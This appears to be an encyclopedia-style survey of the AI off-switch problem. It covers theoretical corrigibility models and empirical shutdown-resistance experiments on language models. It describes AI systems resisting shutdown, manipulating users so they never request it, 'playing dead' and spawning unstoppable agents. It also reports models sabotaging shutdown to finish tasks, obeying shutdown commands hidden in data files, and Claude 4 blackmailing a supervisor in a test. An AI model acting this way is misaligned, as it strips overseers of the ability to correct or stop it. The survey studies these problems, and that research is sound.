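Here π′(U) is how fast the human's willingness to allow the plan rises with its value. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the plan's value and the human's choice tracks that value closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode it just as often but at random.

Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait for the human by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then make worse decisions. If the plan is good 99% of the time and the human errs 5% of the time, a robot that believes the plan is good only 60% of the time will wait and get an average payoff of 0.94, instead of the 0.98 it would get by acting without waiting.

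### Fully updated deference

A robot that watches people for long enough will become more confident about what they want. The table shows that its reason to defer to them disappears as its confidence grows. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this as a problem for any plan to make AI systems corrigible through uncertainty about values.

The problem can arise well before the robot has finished learning. Suppose it has narrowed people's values down to two equally likely possibilities when it sees somebody reach for the switch. If it shuts down, people will carry on without it and achieve 70% of what is possible under their true values. If it stays on and pursues a compromise between the two, it will achieve 50%, so it prefers to shut down. But it may also be able to evade the switch, find out which possibility is right and pursue that one, achieving 95%. If it foresees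 this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves this case out, since the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

Making the robot believe that it can't learn people's values by watching them might close the gap, but Arbital objects that this would also remove the robot's reason to defer. The robot defers because it expects people to act in line with the true values, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of what those values are.

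Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that a robot that has correctly learnt what people want no longer needs an off switch. In the last row of the table, the human is worse off by 0.04 if the robot waits for her. On this view, people who want the robot to defer forever are asking it to ignore what it knows.

The reply assumes that the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose it is 99% sure of plans that are good only 60% of the time. It would act at once and average 0.2, whereas waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time would average 0.55. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the programmed reward function can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands in this way. He would prefer systems that obey as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the rest of their beliefs about human values contain errors.

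Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept correction only on the questions it is uncertain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Such an AI has a reason to let people correct it about the colour but not about the paperclips. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise human utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

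Another reply is that a robot may take a long time to become completely confident, and that it will accept correction while it is still uncertain. Uncertainty could therefore be useful for a time. But people want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake in designing the system, and that mistake could be in how they specified its uncertainty.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

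In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even when the robot has exactly the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational, the robot should sometimes act without letting her decide whether to switch it off.

In the paper's example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

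| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can base her decision only on her version. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an average of 1. In the only optimal arrangement, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, and the human still agrees only on version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

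If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to hers.

Informing the human can make deferring less attractive. Suppose the human doesn't know her version either. The best possible average is then 0.5, and the pair can reach it if the assistant always asks and she always says yes. This deference is worth very little, however, because she approves everything without looking. Once she learns her version, always asking is no longer optimal. Deference can also fall when the two can exchange only a little information.

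*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on this game but does not rely on doubt about what people want. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the method uses *lexicographic* utilities, which rank the agent's goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower goal makes up for failure at a higher one.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define the behaviour people want without assuming anything about the system's goals. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking. It can first influence whether the user asks it to shut down, and later decide whether to do so. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

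- *Obedience*: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- *Vigilance*: the policy ensures that the user requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off with the system shut down.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would leave the user's expected utility at 0 or above, where 0 is a neutral level.

The do() in the first condition matters because a system can affect whether requests occur. Suppose the user would like to stop half of her conversations. Here are five chatbots she might have:

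| Chatbot | Bits shared by request and shutdown | Chance of shutdown under do(request) | Chance of shutdown under do(no request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prevents all requests, and would ignore one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents all requests, but would obey one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she says | 1 | 0 | 1 |

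The two chatbots that prevent requests leave identical logs. Neither has ever disobeyed, because nobody has ever asked it to stop. Since the request never varies, it has zero mutual information with any other variable. To tell the chatbots apart, somebody has to send a request that they fail to prevent. Carey and Everitt define a weaker property, *obedience on distribution*, which holds when the probability of a request that the system fails to carry out is 0. Both chatbots have this property but still violate vigilance.

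A chatbot that always shuts down is obedient, even though the request doesn't affect its behavior. Obedience depends only on what happens after a request, so an obedient system can be safe but useless.

The last row is Carey and Everitt's *manipulate-invert* policy. The chatbot tricks the user into saying the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she says. Its response to the instruction is as strong as possible, with mutual information and causal strength both at 1 bit and an interventional change of size 1. These measures ignore the direction of the response, so they don't show that it is wrong here.

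This chatbot shuts down whenever the user would really like it to, and in that respect it is as good as the obedient one. But if she changes her mind and simply wants the chatbot to do as she says, her utility is −1, which is worse than the 0 she would get from a chatbot that was switched off. Carey and Everitt prove that the chatbot is obedient and the user is vigilant if and only if she is guaranteed to do at least as well as with shutdown after any such change of mind that leaves her vigilant.

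Manipulating people and then correcting for the effect is also fragile. In another of their examples, an operator wants one of three things, and manipulation may shift her report by one place. An agent that correctly predicts the shift can undo it and average slightly more than the 2/3 it would get by leaving her alone and obeying. If it is wrong about whether the shift occurs, it averages −2/3.

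Caution requires that stopping the system be worth at least 0 to the user on average. Without this condition, an obedient system with a vigilant user could still take control of an electricity network in such a way that switching it off would cause a blackout, and the user might then never ask it to stop. When all three conditions hold, the outcome is worth at least 0 to the user on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is worth at least 0 on average.

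The definition still permits some behaviour that Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out. Carey and Everitt point out that a system could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue because the good outweighs the harm. A harder problem is that vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the user's true utility. Designers who could calculate this utility could build a system to maximise it, and would need an off switch much less.

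"Shutdown" also needs a definition, because a system that has passed its work to other programs hasn't really stopped when its own process ends. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether a system that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a similar enough environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave again. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state.

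People can also build a switch that bypasses the system's decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when the program running the model carries it out, so a written refusal has no effect by itself. Such a switch makes obedience easier to guarantee, but a system could still influence whether anyone uses it.

### Making an agent indifferent

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, tries to preserve an agent's response to a shutdown request while removing its incentive to influence whether the request is made. When somebody asks the agent to shut down, it gets a compensating reward that makes its expected total reward the same as it would have been without the request.

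Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 50% chance of a shutdown request, which the agent can block, but doing so reduces its payoff by 1. An ordinary agent expects 5 if it leaves the request alone and 9 if it blocks it. If the agent receives a compensation of 10 for shutting down, it expects 10 if it leaves the request alone and 9 if it blocks it, so it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

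The drawback is that the agent now plans as if no shutdown request will ever come. Suppose the off switch will wear out unless the agent repairs it, and repairs would reduce the value of its task from 10 to 9. The compensation makes up for anything the agent would lose by failing to shut down later, so it lets the switch break. For the same reason, it may create other agents that nobody can shut down.

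The agent also plans by conditioning on there being no shutdown request, rather than by modelling an intervention that removes the request. If operators ask for a shutdown whenever they find a fault, the absence of a request is evidence that there is no fault. The agent will therefore prepare too little for faults.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the conditioning with interventions. The agent maximises

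E[task reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

Suppose the shutdown reward is 0 for shutting down and −100 for failing to. Repairing the switch then scores 9 + 0 = 9, and leaving it broken scores 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent repairs it. The agent also avoids creating agents that it couldn't shut down. It still gains nothing by influencing the request, because the formula sets the request from outside.

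Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human well informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the user gives the agent a small extra reward and sometimes stops her from requesting a shutdown she wants. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her for the extra reward. Preventing the request is a side effect, much as a recommender can change a user's opinions without aiming to. The user's expected utility is −0.25, which is lower than it would be with no agent.

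Researchers have more recently tried to produce a similar indifference through training. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) penalise agents for repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length, so that they learn to choose at random between long and short ones and to do well at whichever they choose. The idea is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs won't sacrifice anything to change when it shuts down. Cullen and colleagues found that the agents were significantly less likely to make such sacrifices in environments unlike those used in training.

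### Telling language models to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would shut it down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the researchers added a request to allow shutdown to the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, although the system prompt normally takes priority.

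Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. It counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
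| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to save its work or hand in its answers early rather than sabotage its shutdown. The third version changed two things at once. Some earlier failures had occurred because the model thought stopping meant running no command at all, so we can't tell how much of the last 16 points came from the clearer priority.

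The DeepMind researchers conclude that the model was unsure which instruction took priority, and that this test detected no drive to survive. A critic replied in a comment on their post that the model was still reasoning in the way people worry about, because it resisted shutdown in order to finish a task. An explicit instruction can override this reasoning in one case, but nobody can write one for every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay on.

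The two sides disagree less about the data than about its importance. In the last version, an agent that cares only about its task has no reason to resist shutdown, and the model didn't resist. That is evidence against a strong wish to survive, but it is also what we would expect of an agent that resists only when shutdown would interfere with its task. Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist when a catastrophe is at stake, but they don't make it safe to assume that they won't.

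In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request at a random point and recorded the model's response. This comes close to estimating P(shutdown | do(request)), because the request arrives regardless of what the agent has been doing. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

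Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the signature check and the instructions naming a trusted operator. They also hid shutdown requests in data files that the models read while working, where the correct response is to carry on. These are the results for the set of tasks with the most failures:

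| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a hidden request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

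People want a system to depend on its operator's decision, but the words of a request are only evidence of that decision. When a model can't verify requests to stop, an outsider can easily disable it if it obeys all of them, and it may ignore its operator if it treats them as doubtful. Gemini mostly made the mistake of obeying too readily, while Qwen mostly doubted too much.

Doubt doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models put the unfinished task first. When told to stop because it had almost used up its budget, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures were closer to clerical errors. In about 18% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

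No experiment of this kind can establish obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, because their definition requires compliance with a probability of exactly 1. A model that complies in all of 1,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. To test for this, experimenters have to let the model influence the request. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.
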